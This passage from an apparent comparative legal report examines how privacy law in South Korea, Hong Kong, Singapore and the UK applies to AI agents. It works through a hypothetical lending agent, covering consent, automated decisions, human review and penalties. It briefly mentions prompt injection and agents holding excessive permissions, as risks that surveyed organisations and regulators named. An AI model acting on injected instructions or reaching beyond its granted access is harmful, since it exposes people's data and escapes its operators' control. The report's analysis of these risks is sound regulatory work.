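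The right to an explanation is broader than the right to refuse. Under Article 37-2(2), people can ask for an explanation whenever a controller has made an automated decision about them. The decision need not have a significant effect, and there is no exception for contracts, so an applicant who gets a loan at a poor interest rate can ask too. Controllers must also publish their criteria and procedures for automated decisions. A lender using an agent could publish its criteria for granting loans and the tools the agent may use.

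Both rights apply only to completely automated decisions, so the lender could again point to its clerk's approval. The article does not specify how much a person must do, but a September 2024 notice from the PIPC sets criteria for what counts as automated decision-making. According to Baker McKenzie's *Artificial Intelligence, Profiling and Automated Decision Making*, the notice also covers significant effects and the grounds for limiting a refusal.

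For loans, the credit statute is probably more useful. As Chambers explains, it lets applicants find out which credit information led to a refusal, ask for an explanation of an automated assessment and object to the result. South Korea's AI Framework Act, in force since 22 January 2026, classes AI used to assess credit for loans as high-impact. Companies that provide such AI must notify users and manage its risks, and may have to explain its results to the people affected.

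### Does consent suit agents?

The PIPC (2026) made its case for reform when it opened a public consultation on 6 August. It traces the current rules to the mid-1990s, when companies collected data, used it and then destroyed it. An agent may connect to other agents and outside tools during a task, and the PIPC argues that each connection might require new consent. People already get so many consent requests that they agree without understanding them, which the PIPC calls consent fatigue. It concludes that agents require a new accountability structure and plans to announce its reform by the end of 2026.

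The lending task only partly supports this argument. A lender that restricts its agent may need no consents for steps 2 to 5, because PIPA offers other legal bases. The PIPC acknowledges that the law has added such bases and that companies keep asking for consent anyway. Most of the seven consents in the unrestricted version arise because another company wants the data for its own purposes or because the agent reads more than it needs, and asking permission for those things seems reasonable.

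The PIPC's argument is stronger for a personal assistant, which may need a different set of services for every errand. If the owner has to approve each service, booking through the assistant may take about as much effort as booking directly.

The case against loosening consent requirements is that people would lose their only way to stop a use of their data before it happens. They can later request an explanation, a correction or a halt to processing, but by then the agent may have sent the data to five companies. If controllers could replace consent with their own risk assessment, the company that benefits from the use would also judge whether it was acceptable. The loss would affect a Korean loan applicant more than a European one, because the contract exception in Korea already removes the applicant's right to refuse the decision.

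The PIPC could reply that someone who clicks through seven consent requests has very little control. If the reform moved agents from consent to legitimate interests and left Article 37-2 unchanged, more people could refuse an agent's decisions. The article currently lets people refuse a decision based on legitimate interests, but not one based on consent.

The best compromise is probably to keep requiring consent where it gives people a real choice, such as for sensitive data and for recipients that use data for their own purposes, and to stop requiring it for tools that only carry out the controller's instructions. PIPA's outsourcing rules already come close to this. They would work better for agents if a controller could approve a class of tools in advance under standard terms, without a new contract and public notice for each one.

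None of this helps the friend in the assistant task. PIPA probably doesn't apply to the phone's owner, because it covers only those who handle personal data as part of their work. But the agent's supplier would need the friend's separate consent for the health data, as in China. A reform that loosened the rule for ordinary data would not change this requirement unless it also amended Article 23.

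### A survey of 15 organisations

On 23 September 2026, Kim Byoung-pil, a professor at KAIST, presented a study of how organisations use agents at a meeting of the PIPC's public-private council on AI privacy. 방's *AI에이전트 시대, 프라이버시보호는?* (2026) reports that the study consisted of interviews in July and August with 15 Korean and foreign organisations that develop or use AI. The organisations used agents for tasks such as writing software, searching internal documents and supporting customers, according to 최's *AI가 '알아서' 일하는 에이전틱 AI 시대* (2026).

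People generally still gave final approval for four kinds of action: transactions and payments, changes to personal data, sending data outside the organisation, and changes to permissions. The organisations could name more than one legal uncertainty:

| Where the organisations were unsure how the rules apply | Number out of 15 |
|---|---|
| The status and liability of each party | 8 |
| How far users can delegate their authority to an agent | 7 |
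| The purposes for which they may use data that an agent generates or combines | 6 |
| How long to keep conversation records and long-term memory | 6 |

With only 15 organisations, the difference between eight and six means little, and the figures measure what organisations find unclear, not how often agents cause harm. But the uncertainties match the difficult parts of the lending task quite well. The scoring company's status determines how many consents the lender needs at step 4, and the last two rows of the table describe the profile at step 5.

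Approving external transfers is harder for a busy lender. Checking 10,000 summaries a month for 30 seconds each would take 83 hours, and the checks would probably soon resemble the clerk's batch approvals. Some of the organisations instead had a separate permissions system, not the model, control whether data could leave. Others limited agents' permissions or tested them in isolated environments. The main risks they named were excessive permissions and prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in material the model reads.

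Kim wanted the regulator's guidance to specify which tasks an agent may carry out without approval, when to delete logs and memory, and how developers, service operators and tool providers should share responsibility. He also called for discussion of which legal basis applies when an agent uses an outside tool on its own.

### The regulator's guidance

As of 7 December 2026, the PIPC had not published its guidance on agents, but its chair, Song Kyung Hee, told reporters that day that it was nearly finished and would come out that month (안, 2026, *송경희 개보위원장 "AI 에이전트, 최소한의 개인정보에만 접근해야"*). She said the guidance would explain as clearly as possible how existing law applies to agents and look at where new rules may be necessary. She stressed that agents should access only the minimum data needed for an instruction, and that developers and service providers are responsible for safety measures when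 agents connect to outside tools. The PIPC also plans to take the interviews into account.

Many of these concerns date from an internal meeting in March. The PIPC worried that an agent's authority could grow unintentionally as it links services, that prompt injection could expose sensitive data, and that such data could build up in memory, according to MLex's *South Korean regulator explores privacy risks from emerging agentic AI systems* (2026).

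Song also suggested a partial solution to the consent problem. In her view, a person who gives an agent an instruction can be taken to have consented to the use of their data for it, but not to the collection of more data than it needs (고 (2026), in *송경희 개보위원장 “AI 에이전트 가이드라인, 연내 공개”*). This would spare the owner of a phone assistant many consent requests. It is hard to reconcile with PIPA, which requires a controller seeking consent to state the purpose, the data, how long it will keep the data and the right to refuse. A user who says "Book me a table for Friday" is given none of that information. The contract basis, which covers steps that a person requests, might support the same idea better. Neither basis would cover the friend's data, because the friend gave no instruction.

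### The exception for AI development

From 9 March 2027, a new exception will allow companies to develop AI with personal data that they lawfully collected for another purpose. The National Assembly passed it in August. In *The PIPA Amendment Bill for AI Development Passed at the National Assembly* (2026), the regulator, the PIPC, presents it as a lawful basis for developing AI in the public interest. A developer must show that anonymised data, or data with identifying details replaced, would not be enough, and that the project serves a public interest or social need. It must also take stronger safety measures and get the PIPC's approval. 박's *AI 개발에 개인정보 이용 시 책임자 지정* (2026) reports that a draft decree of 23 November would require developers to appoint a responsible person and delete the data once they no longer need it.

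The exception covers developing AI, not what an agent does with data once it is in use. A lender might apply to train a fraud-detection model on old loan applications if it could show a sufficient public interest. When its agent reads new applications, searches the web and sends out summaries, the ordinary rules apply to every step. A developer also could not use the exception for messages that an assistant had collected unlawfully.

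### Penalties and investigators

The larger administrative penalties can ordinarily reach 3% of a company's total revenue, excluding revenue unrelated to the violation. Since 2023 the company has had to prove which revenue is unrelated, and Chambers notes that penalties have risen as a result.

On 11 September 2026, the maximum penalty rose to 10% of total revenue for certain serious cases. *Cybersecurity 2026* (Ko, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists repeated violations within three years and damage to at least 10 million people, if caused by intent or gross negligence. At 10,000 applications a month, the lender would need about 83 years to collect data on that many people, so repeated violations are the bigger concern for it. The supplier of a popular phone assistant could reach the threshold with a single leak. Companies that have invested actively in data protection can have their penalties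 cut by up to 40%, according to Financial News' *Severe Fine of 10% of Total Revenue for Leaks* (2026).

The largest penalty so far came before that change, on 11 June 2026, when the PIPC fined the e-commerce company Coupang KRW 624.681 billion (about $409 million). A former employee had taken data on about 37.56 million people, and the fine was 4.6 times the previous record, against SK Telecom (박, 2026, *‘3756만 개인정보 유출’ 쿠팡에 과징금 6247억원*). Reuters calculated that the fine was 1.4% of Coupang's 2025 revenue (*South Korea fines Coupang $409m in country's largest data breach penalty*, 2026), so even the old ceiling would have allowed a larger one.

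The leak accounted for KRW 423.6 billion of the total. The other KRW 201.1 billion was for collecting personal data without authorisation or consent, according to *South Korea issues Won624.68bn fine on Coupang over data breach* (Vimal, 2026). This second part alone exceeds the entire SK Telecom fine of about KRW 134.8 billion. It also matters more for agents, because an agent can collect data without a legal basis even if its security is perfect.

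People whose data leaks through a controller's deliberate act or negligence can also claim up to KRW 3 million each, and the controller must prove it was not at fault. If the lender's agent leaked one month's applications, the claims could reach KRW 30 billion. But PIPA does not provide for class actions for damages, so applicants would have to sue individually or apply for collective mediation.

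The PIPC is already busy, having received more than twice as many breach reports in 2026 by October as in all of 2025. Companies are also challenging its penalties more often. They filed seven lawsuits contesting KRW 167.4 billion in penalties in the first 11 months of 2025, up from three contesting KRW 61.1 billion in 2024. Song said on 7 December that the number of investigators would rise in early 2027, after talks within the government had concluded, but she gave no figure. For now, the investigators who would handle a complaint that an agent shared someone's name without consent also have more than 1,000 reported leaks to deal with.

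## Hong Kong and Singapore: general principles applied through guidance

Hong Kong and Singapore both have data protection statutes made up largely of broad principles. Neither jurisdiction gives people a general right to refuse an automated decision or have one reviewed. In 2026 both published guidance on how organisations should use agents, but a company doesn't break the law merely by ignoring that guidance.

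Some of the guidance explains existing statutory duties. For instance, a Hong Kong lender that never clears its agent's memory breaks the statute as well as departing from the guidance. Other recommendations, such as keeping a person in control of important decisions, are not required by statute.

### Hong Kong's Ordinance

Hong Kong's *Personal Data (Privacy) Ordinance* (2022), which dates from the 1990s and has been amended several times, contains six data protection principles but no list of legal bases. A controller may collect personal data for any lawful purpose directly related to its activities, if the data is necessary and not excessive and the controller collects it by fair means. When it collects data from the data subject, it must tell them the purpose, "in general or specific terms", and the classes of recipient.

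The lender therefore needs no consent to read the loan application or the bank feed. Its notice can mention "fraud-scoring companies" without naming one, so the agent may choose among them during a run, which Chinese law would not allow. Section 33, which would restrict transfers abroad, was not yet in force as of the October 2022 consolidated text.

The rule on new purposes is stricter. A controller needs the person's express and voluntary consent to use data for anything other than the original purpose or a directly related one.

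The Ordinance treats opinions as data, so it covers an agent's inferences. If an applicant disputes the agent's guess that they are getting divorced, and the lender isn't satisfied that the guess is wrong, the lender must attach a note of the objection so that nobody can use the guess without seeing the note. The agent's memory would have to keep the note with the guess.

Section 30 comes closest to a right against automated decisions. It covers "matching procedures", in which software compares data about ten or more people with data collected about them for another purpose. The comparison must aim to produce or verify information that could support action against them. The controller generally needs each person's express consent or the regulator's. Before acting against anyone because of a match, the controller must give that person written reasons and seven days to object, unless this would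 prejudice the investigation of an offence.

The lender's agent checks 10,000 applicants a month against court registers, and a refusal harms the applicant's interests, so section 30 may well apply. The lender could argue that it collected all the data for one purpose, deciding on loans, or that the agent compares only one applicant at a time. If those arguments failed, an applicant whom the agent had confused with a debtor could correct the mistake before the refusal, whereas in Brazil the applicant can only ask for a review afterwards. The regulator's guidance on agents does not mention section 30.

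### The August 2026 guidance

Hong Kong's regulator is the Office of the Privacy Commissioner for Personal Data (PCPD). Its guidance, PCPD (2026), makes nine recommendations, most of them tied to one of the six principles. It adds a security checklist that draws on China's TC260 guidelines. The main recommendations go further than the Ordinance in these ways:

| Topic | What the Ordinance requires | What the guidance recommends |
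|---|---|---|
| Collection | Only data that is necessary and not excessive | Clear limits on the information and systems an agent may reach for each purpose |
| Accuracy | All practicable steps to keep data accurate | Human review, step-by-step prompting, looking up sources, fine-tuning |
| Agent memory | Erasing data that the purpose no longer requires | Maximum retention periods for conversation histories, caches and long-term memory |
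| New purposes | Express consent | Defining the agent's purposes, and when a person must oversee it |
| Access rights | All practicable steps to keep data secure | The minimum rights for the task, and no administrator account |
| Logs | No general duty to log what an agent does | Recording actions, times, tools, data accessed and reasons for decisions |
| Human control | No general duty | A person with final control over decisions that may significantly affect people |

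On collection, the guidance gives much the same warning as the ICO against gathering data in case it proves useful later.

Prompting the lender's model to reason in steps, one of the accuracy techniques, may reduce errors, but it can't establish whether a court judgment belongs to the applicant or to someone with the same name. Comparing identity card numbers could establish this. The guidance warns against giving agents such numbers arbitrarily, but preventing a mistaken refusal seems a good enough reason.

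The recommendations on logs and retention are in tension. A log of everything the agent read would be a second copy of the bank feed, and the retention rule would apply to it too. The lender could instead log that the agent read six salary payments at 10:42, with a reference to the original file. An auditor could then trace the decision without the lender storing the payments twice.

Human control covers "high-stakes, irreversible or atypical actions", such as transferring personal data to third parties and permanently deleting personal data. Read literally, this would require a person to approve the deletion of each of the lender's 10,000 monthly profiles, which would take 25 hours at nine seconds each and achieve very little. It would make more sense for a person to approve the deletion schedule and check a sample. Approving a general rule would not be enough for refusals, because the reviewer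 has to look at the individual case.

The guidance also holds organisations accountable for their agents, as the ICO does. According to the law firm Bird & Bird, a company that decides how much authority and information an agent gets is probably still the controller under the Ordinance.

### Advice for individuals

Five of the nine recommendations also apply to individuals who process personal data with agents. They cover collection, accuracy, retention, new purposes and security. But the Ordinance has the usual household exemption from all six principles, so the recommendations are probably just good advice for the phone's owner in the assistant task.

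Three cases that the regulator announced on the same day suggest that the exemption has limits. According to PCPD's *Privacy Commissioner’s Office (1) Follows up on Three Cases Involving Misuse* (2026), three domestic workers had given their employers' addresses or phone numbers to lenders when applying for loans. The employers received overdue notices or messages about the debts, including a threat to send debt collectors to one employer's home. The Commissioner found that all three workers had used the data for a new purpose without consent, and sent them warning letters.

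If a worker's phone agent had filled in the form with the same details, the worker would presumably have broken the same rule. The cases also matter to lenders because a loan application can contain data about people who never agreed to be included. An agent that stores every name it reads would keep the employer's details along with the applicant's.

### What the Commissioner can do

Breaching one of the six principles is not itself an offence, but the Commissioner can investigate and serve an enforcement notice ordering the controller to correct the breach and, where appropriate, prevent a recurrence. Ignoring the notice is an offence. CLIC, a legal information service, gives the maximum penalties as two years in prison and a fine of HK$50,000 on a first conviction or HK$100,000 after that. Tang, of the law firm Hugill & Ip, notes that the Commissioner cannot impose an administrative fine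 for a data breach. A lender whose agent misused 10,000 applications could therefore avoid a fine by fixing the problem when ordered to.

The law is much harsher on marketing. Before using data to sell something to a specific person, a company must tell them which data it will use and for what class of products, and obtain their consent. An indication that they don't object counts as consent. Failing to do this can lead to a fine of HK$500,000 and three years in prison, even if the Commissioner has never served a notice. The insurance offer at step 7 is therefore the riskiest part of the lending task under Hong Kong criminal law. The lender would have a defence if it had taken all reasonable precautions, so it should stop the agent from contacting anyone who hasn't consented.

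Actual fines have been small. In 2015 a magistrate fined Hong Kong Broadband Network HK$30,000 in the first conviction under the current marketing rules. It is hard to establish whether that is still the largest fine, because courts impose fines case by case. OLN's *S50B of the Personal Data (Privacy) Ordinance being implemented* describes the first jail sentence, imposed in 2014 for making a false statement to the Commissioner, and the first conviction of a company director, in 2017, for failing to comply with one of the Commissioner's requirements. Both cases concerned dealings with the regulator, not the misuse of data.

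Applicants can also sue for damage, including injury to feelings. A controller has a defence if it took reasonable care, or if inaccurate data accurately records what it received from someone else. The lender could rely on the second defence if the court register was wrong, but not if the agent attached a correctly recorded judgment to the wrong applicant.

### Consent and its exceptions in Singapore

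Singapore's Personal Data Protection Act 2012 starts from consent, like India's, but has far wider exceptions. It also recognises three kinds of deemed consent, in which the law treats someone as having agreed because of what they did or did not do. The main options for the lender are:

| Option | Main conditions | Use in the lending task |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | The company states its purpose, and does not demand consent to more than the service reasonably needs | Reading the bank feed |
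| Deemed consent by conduct | The person volunteers the data for the purpose, and it is reasonable that they would | Reading the application |
| Deemed consent by contractual necessity | Passing on the data is reasonably necessary for a contract with the person | Fraud scoring |
| Deemed consent by notification | The company finds no likely adverse effect, notifies the person and allows time to opt out | Very limited, because a refusal is an adverse effect |
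| Legitimate interests | The interests outweigh any adverse effect; the company assesses this beforehand and discloses that it relies on this exception | Fraud scoring |
| Business improvement | The company needs identifiable data, and a reasonable person would consider the use appropriate | Improving the lending model |

The Act also lets companies use publicly available data without consent, which covers much of the web search in step 3. When the lender sends the summary abroad in step 4, it must ensure that the data keeps a comparable standard of protection.

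To rely on the legitimate-interests exception, the lender must complete its assessment before it uses the data, so an agent can't pick an unfamiliar tool during a run and leave the assessment until later. The lender could assess a class of tools in advance, such as fraud-scoring services that delete summaries within a week, and limit the agent to those.

The business improvement exception may let the lender work out which insurance products suit a customer. The lender should still ask for consent before sending the offer, because neither the legitimate interests exception nor deemed consent by notification covers direct marketing messages.

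The Act also requires companies to make a reasonable effort to keep data accurate and complete if they are likely to use it for a decision that affects someone. This resembles India's accuracy duty but allows for reasonable mistakes. An applicant who is refused a loan can ask to see the data and have it corrected, but can't demand that a person reconsider the decision.

The Personal Data Protection Commission enforces the Act. It can order a company to stop using data or destroy it, and can impose a penalty of up to S$1 million. If the company's annual turnover in Singapore exceeds S$10 million, the maximum is 10% of that turnover.

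The largest penalty appears to be the S$750,000 fine that the Commission imposed in 2019 on Integrated Health Information Systems, which ran computer systems for public hospitals. It also fined the hospital group SingHealth S$250,000 over the same breach, which exposed data on about 1.5 million patients. The maximum fine was then S$1 million per organisation. In 2025, under the higher maximum, the Commission fined the casino resort Marina Bay Sands S$315,000.

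### Singapore's framework for agents

On 22 January 2026, Singapore launched its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI at the World Economic Forum in Davos. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the digital ministry's announcement, calls it the first comprehensive guide of its kind. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates the technology and media industries, wrote it. Baker McKenzie (2026) lists its four parts, which would apply to the lender roughly as follows:

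1. **Assess and limit the risks beforehand.** The lender decides whether lending suits an agent at all, and which data and tools it may reach.
2. **Make people meaningfully accountable.** Named staff answer for the agent, and certain steps need a person's approval.
3. **Use technical controls.** The lender tests the agent before launch and monitors it afterwards.
4. **Enable users to act responsibly.** Applicants learn that they are dealing with an agent, and staff learn how it fails.

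The fourth part distinguishes two groups of users. Conventus Law reports that the first group should receive information about the agent's use and limitations and have a human contact for problems, while the second mainly needs training. If the lender treats its applicants as part of the first group, a refused applicant has someone to call, but that person has no duty to reopen or reverse the decision.

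The IMDA updated the framework on 20 May. According to Baker McKenzie (2026), the new version responds to industry feedback and adds best practices and case studies. These cover topics including systems with several agents, agents supplied by other companies, and automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. The lender's clerk is a good example of automation bias.

CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos* describes the framework as a best-practice guide. The framework does not amend the Act or create exceptions to it, so an agent that follows every recommendation can still breach the Act by using data without valid consent. The framework still matters under the Act in practice, because the IMDA also serves as the Personal Data Protection Commission. The Act often requires what is "reasonable", and a lender that ignored the regulator's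 advice on limiting agents' access would find it harder to argue that its security was reasonable. The advice on human approval is less closely tied to the Act, which doesn't require such approval.

### How long may the profile stay in memory?

Suppose the lender refuses an applicant on 1 March. Its agent's memory now holds a profile containing the applicant's salary, a court judgment, a fraud score and the guess about a divorce. Neither law sets a fixed deadline for deleting the profile.

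In Hong Kong, the lender must take all practicable steps to erase data that it no longer needs for the purpose or a directly related one, unless another law forbids erasure or the public interest favours keeping the data. The purpose largely ends with the refusal, although the lender can reasonably keep the profile while the applicant can still ask it to reconsider. If it allows 30 days for that, the lender should erase the agent's copy by the end of March. Keeping the profile in case the applicant returns next year would be hard to justify, and the salary figure might be wrong by then.

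Failing to erase the profile also breaches section 26 of the Ordinance, which is separate from the six principles. Breaching that section without a reasonable excuse is an offence with a maximum fine of HK$10,000, so retention is one of the few parts of the agent guidance where breaking the underlying law can lead directly to prosecution.

Singapore's rule is looser. The lender must delete the data, or remove whatever links it to the applicant, once keeping it no longer serves the purpose it was collected for and is no longer necessary for legal or business purposes. Detecting repeated fraud is a plausible business purpose, so the lender might be able to keep the fraud score longer than in Hong Kong. It would struggle to find a business purpose for keeping the guess about the divorce.

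In both places, the time limit for most civil claims is six years, so the lender may need to keep some records to defend itself in court. That justifies archiving the application, the evidence and the reasons for refusal, but not leaving them in agent memory, where the agent could reuse them for another task. In Hong Kong, the lender must also use a contract or other means to stop its processors from keeping data longer than necessary. This would apply to a fraud-scoring company even if it only returns scores.

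### May the lender use the profile to improve its model?

The two laws probably lead to opposite results. The Hong Kong guidance uses training language models as an example of how data could end up being used beyond its original purpose. In Hong Kong, the lender should get express consent, because the applicant supplied the data for one loan and the training would mainly affect decisions about other people. The lender could still argue that building a better lending model is directly related to lending.

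The Ordinance exempts research only if the lender uses the data for nothing else and the results identify nobody. A model used every day to decide loans looks more like a product than a research result. The lender could avoid needing the exemption by training on data from which it is not practicable to identify anyone, since that is no longer personal data.

Singapore's business improvement exception covers improving a company's services and, according to the Commission's 2024 guidelines on AI systems, can cover developing and testing those systems. The lender must still show that it can't reasonably achieve the same result without identifiable data. A lending model may need to connect a person's income with their later repayments, but it has no obvious need for names or clinic payments. The use must also be one that a reasonable person would consider appropriate, which seems likely for salary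 data and unlikely for the guess about the divorce.

The lender should settle this before training begins, because deleting a profile from agent memory does not remove what a model has already learned from it. A model can sometimes reproduce parts of its training data. The lender can satisfy both laws by anonymising the useful fields first and deleting the rest on schedule.

### Is guidance enough?

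Regulators can produce guidance quickly. Walsh (2026), in *Hong Kong Privacy Commissioner claws back privacy protection from agentic AI tools*, reports that the PCPD warned the public about OpenClaw and other agent tools on 16 March. Its full guidance followed five months later, using Chinese security guidelines that were less than two months old. Singapore revised its framework within four months. Brazil's regulator, by contrast, has no date for its final rule on reviewing automated decisions. Guidance can also cover details that would soon be out of date in a statute, such as plugins, caches and administrator accounts.

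Companies could ignore the Hong Kong guidance, which is not law, but the law firm Linklaters says it indicates what the regulator regards as compliant. A cautious company therefore has good reason to follow it, but a company that expects, at worst, an order to correct its mistakes has less reason to do so.

There is some evidence of uptake from before the agent guidance. PCPD's *The Privacy Commissioner’s Office has Completed Compliance Checks on 60 Organisations* (2026) found that 24 of the organisations collected or used personal data through AI. Their practices were as follows:

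| Practice | Organisations out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Tested AI systems before using them | 23 |
| Assessed the impact on privacy beforehand | 19 |
| Kept a person in control of decisions | 19 |
| Consulted the regulator's AI guidance | 15 |
| Kept personal data collected through AI | 7 |
| Mentioned AI in the notices they gave people when collecting data | 7 |

Another seven planned to consult the guidance, and the regulator found no breaches. The share of organisations keeping data had fallen by about 50 percentage points since 2025, but the 2026 checks covered more sectors, so the two groups may not be comparable. Every organisation that had consulted the regulator's general AI framework kept a person in control. The framework may have helped, but careful organisations may also be more likely to read guidance.

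The figure for notices is less encouraging, since it had not changed from the previous year. Bird & Bird also calls openness about AI a known gap in the market. It isn't surprising that companies test agents more than they tell customers about them, since testing protects the company as well as its customers, while disclosure may put some customers off. Singapore's case studies show that some companies have applied its framework, but not how many have ignored it.

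Hong Kong's Commissioner can go further than guidance without new legislation by approving a code of practice, after consulting those affected. Breaking a code is not an offence, but in legal proceedings it can count as proof that a company broke the underlying rule, unless the company shows that it complied in some other way. Lenders already have such a code for consumer credit data. The agent guidance is presented as general reference material and does not have the legal status of a code.

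Turning the recommendations on memory and access rights into a code would give them real force without a new statute. A code would do less for human control, because it can only give practical guidance on requirements already in the Ordinance. The Commissioner could perhaps treat a human check as a practicable step towards accuracy, which would help an applicant the agent had mistaken for a debtor. An applicant the agent refused unfairly on the basis of accurate data would still need the legislature to create a right to a human decision.

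## The United Kingdom: what counts as human involvement

The UK kept the GDPR after it left the EU, under the name UK GDPR. On 5 February 2026, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22, the rule on automated decisions. Companies may now let software make most significant decisions about people, as long as they tell people about the decisions and let them challenge the results.

The Act also defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement", and draft guidance from the regulator, the ICO, explains how much a person has to do. The clerk in the lending task approves 200 refusals in 30 minutes, or one every nine seconds, which is almost certainly too little involvement to count as meaningful.

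### From restriction to permission

Fieldfisher's *Article 22* reproduces the old rule, which had the GDPR's three exceptions for contracts, legal authority and explicit consent. Four new articles replace it:

| Article | What it does |
|---|---|
| 22A | Defines a significant decision and a solely automated one |
| 22B | Restricts solely automated decisions that use sensitive data or rely on one particular legal basis |
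| 22C | Requires safeguards for all other solely automated significant decisions, and for those that Article 22B allows |
| 22D | Lets a government minister adjust the definitions and add to the safeguards |

The ICO describes this as a change "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* (2026). A lender no longer has to show that automation is necessary for the loan contract. It can rely on its legitimate interests instead, which makes it easier to justify using an agent that is convenient but not necessary.

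A decision is significant if it has a legal effect on the person or a similarly significant one. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a chapter of the draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Favourable decisions can count too, because Article 22A does not require an "adverse" effect, unlike the Act's parallel rules for the police. A granted loan creates a contract, so the lender's approvals, which no clerk sees, are probably automated decisions that need safeguards.

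Some refusals may fall outside the rules. The ICO does not regard software as making a decision when it only applies a simple rule that a person has set, such as which payment cards a shop accepts. Automatically refusing everyone under 18 would be similar. Judging whether an applicant is a fraud risk is different, because the agent has to evaluate personal data.

Article 22C requires the controller to give people information about the decision and to let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. If a lender's agent refuses an applicant because it has confused them with a debtor of the same name, the lender must tell the applicant about the automated refusal, accept evidence of the mistake and, if the applicant asks, have a member of staff look at the case. Having a second agent look at it would not be enough, although Brazil's right to a review may allow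 that. Article 22C sets no deadline for these steps and doesn't specify how detailed the information must be.

### The nine-second test

The statute names only one factor for deciding whether human involvement is meaningful, which is how far profiling produced the decision. Profiling means using software to evaluate things like someone's finances, health or reliability. The agent's summary, the fraud score and the recommendation are nearly all profiling, so the clerk's involvement is less likely to count as meaningful. The ICO explains that profiling is often complex and therefore hard for a reviewer to challenge.

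The draft guidance adds five criteria, which the reviewer should meet for every decision:

| What the reviewer should do or have | The clerk now | A procedure that would probably pass |
|---|---|---|
| Review the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome | Acts before the refusal goes out, but has no time to review it | Reviews each case before the lender sends the refusal |
| Be able to influence the outcome | Approves a batch | Opens each application separately and can send it back for more checks |
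| Have discretion and authority to change the decision | Unclear | Can grant the loan without asking a manager |
| Understand the system's logic, limits and risks | Unclear | Knows what the fraud score measures and how the agent mixes up people with similar names |
| Take the relevant data into account | Sees a name and a score | Compares the salary payments, court judgment and identity details |

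The clerk fails the first and last criteria, however much authority the job description gives them. Checking a sample of refusals would not solve this, because the ICO treats the unchecked ones as solely automated. Designing the agent does not count as human involvement either, because people did that before anyone applied for a loan. The lender should also record what the reviewer did.

The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* gives a very similar example from recruitment. Software grades job candidates red, amber or green. The manager has been trained to review every score, but only glances at the red candidates before rejecting them. The ICO classes those rejections as solely automated, even though the manager could have read every candidate's answers and so had access to more information than the lender's clerk.

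The ICO found that most employers believed their tools only supported human decisions, but the evidence suggested that the tools often made the decisions. The ICO also cited a survey of 1,000 British HR and recruitment professionals, 37% of whom said they automated rejections entirely.

Neither the statute nor the guidance sets a minimum review time, and nine seconds might be enough to refuse a loan application that lists no income. But nine seconds each isn't enough to refuse 200 people in a row on the basis of bank records, court registers and a score from another company.

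The lender would also need to check whether a slower review works. If reviewers overturn few refusals, that could mean either that the agent is good or that the reviewers are inattentive. A better check would be to plant 20 mistaken refusals among the real ones each month and count how many the reviewers catch.

### A real review or real safeguards

As before, the example lender refuses 4,000 of its 10,000 monthly applicants. It can lawfully use either meaningful human involvement in every decision or automated decisions with safeguards, because the ICO lets employers choose between the two and the same provisions apply to lenders.

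| Procedure | Staff time per month | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk approves batches, nine seconds per refusal | 10 hours | Solely automated; unlawful without safeguards |
| Trained reviewer spends ten minutes on each refusal | 667 hours | Probably not solely automated |
| Agent refuses alone; 5% of those refused ask for a person, who spends 15 minutes on each case | 50 hours | Solely automated; lawful with safeguards, unless Article 22B forbids it |

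Reviewing every refusal properly would take more than four full-time employees. The lender needs safeguards for its automated approvals anyway, so most lenders in its position would presumably extend them to refusals and stop using a clerk. The current procedure is the worst of the three because the lender pays for a clerk, wrongly concludes that its refusals are not automated, and so may never offer refused applicants the safeguards.

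A combination might work best. The agent could decide the clear cases, with safeguards, and send the 400 closest ones to a reviewer, who would need about 67 hours at ten minutes each.

The point at which a person is involved also matters. The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) warns that if an organisation misidentifies the decision, it can easily misjudge whether a person was involved at the right point. If the lender refuses everyone whose fraud score exceeds 80, the scoring tool has in effect made the decision, and a reviewer who cannot question the score is involved too late. The EU's highest court reached a similar conclusion about credit scores in 2023. With an agent, the decisive step may be its choice of which court judgment to link to the applicant, so a reviewer needs to see that step as well as the recommendation.

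### When the agent infers an illness

Article 22B is much stricter about sensitive data. A significant decision based even partly on such data may not be solely automated unless the controller meets one of two conditions:

- the decision is based entirely on data that the person has explicitly consented to the controller using;
- the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, or the law requires or authorises it, and there is also a substantial public interest.

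A single inference in the middle of a run can mean that the agent is no longer allowed to make a decision. For example, the agent might notice payments to a kidney clinic and mark the loan applicant down. Explicit consent for the bank feed would not be enough if the agent also used a court register, because the consent has to cover everything the decision is based on. An ordinary loan would also rarely involve a substantial public interest.

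The ICO anticipated this problem in its January 2026 study of agents and wanted organisations to assess whether an agent might infer sensitive facts. If it might, they need a legal basis and a separate justification for using sensitive data, and they should tell people about the possibility. Alternatively, they could restrict what the agent can infer. The lender could do this by giving the agent only the salary payments.

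The other restriction in Article 22B, which is easier to overlook, concerns recognised legitimate interests, a seventh legal basis that the Act added to the GDPR's six. This basis covers certain purposes in the public interest, including preventing crime, and spares the controller from weighing them against the person's interests. But a controller that relies on it, even partly, for the data behind a significant decision may not fully automate that decision. Fraud is a crime, so the lender might be tempted to use this basis for the fraud check at step 4, but a person would then have to review every resulting refusal properly. Relying on ordinary legitimate interests would require more paperwork but would not rule out automating the decision.

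The UK has also loosened its rule on using personal data for new purposes. Hogan Lovells' *AI and Automated Decision-Making in the UK (Part I)* (2026) says organisations have significantly more latitude to reuse personal data for training and developing AI. The Act lists some purposes that automatically count as compatible with the original one, such as detecting crime. Selling insurance is not on the list, so at step 7 the lender must still show that the two purposes are compatible. If it collected the bank feed on the basis of consent, it generally needs fresh consent.

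### Controllers along a chain of suppliers

The ICO's January study sets out early thinking and is not formal guidance. Among the new risks from agents, the ICO lists the difficulty of working out who is a controller and who is a processor along the supply chain, but it offers no formula for doing so. It notes that developers and users lack full control over what an agent does but still control whether to deploy it and how much risk to accept. The ICO also expects suppliers to put controls in place before they sell an agent, because members of the public are unlikely to have the skills to do so.

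Applying the usual definition of a controller to the lender's agent gives roughly this result:

| Company | What it decides | Likely role |
|---|---|---|
| Lender | To use an agent for loans, and which data it may read | Controller |
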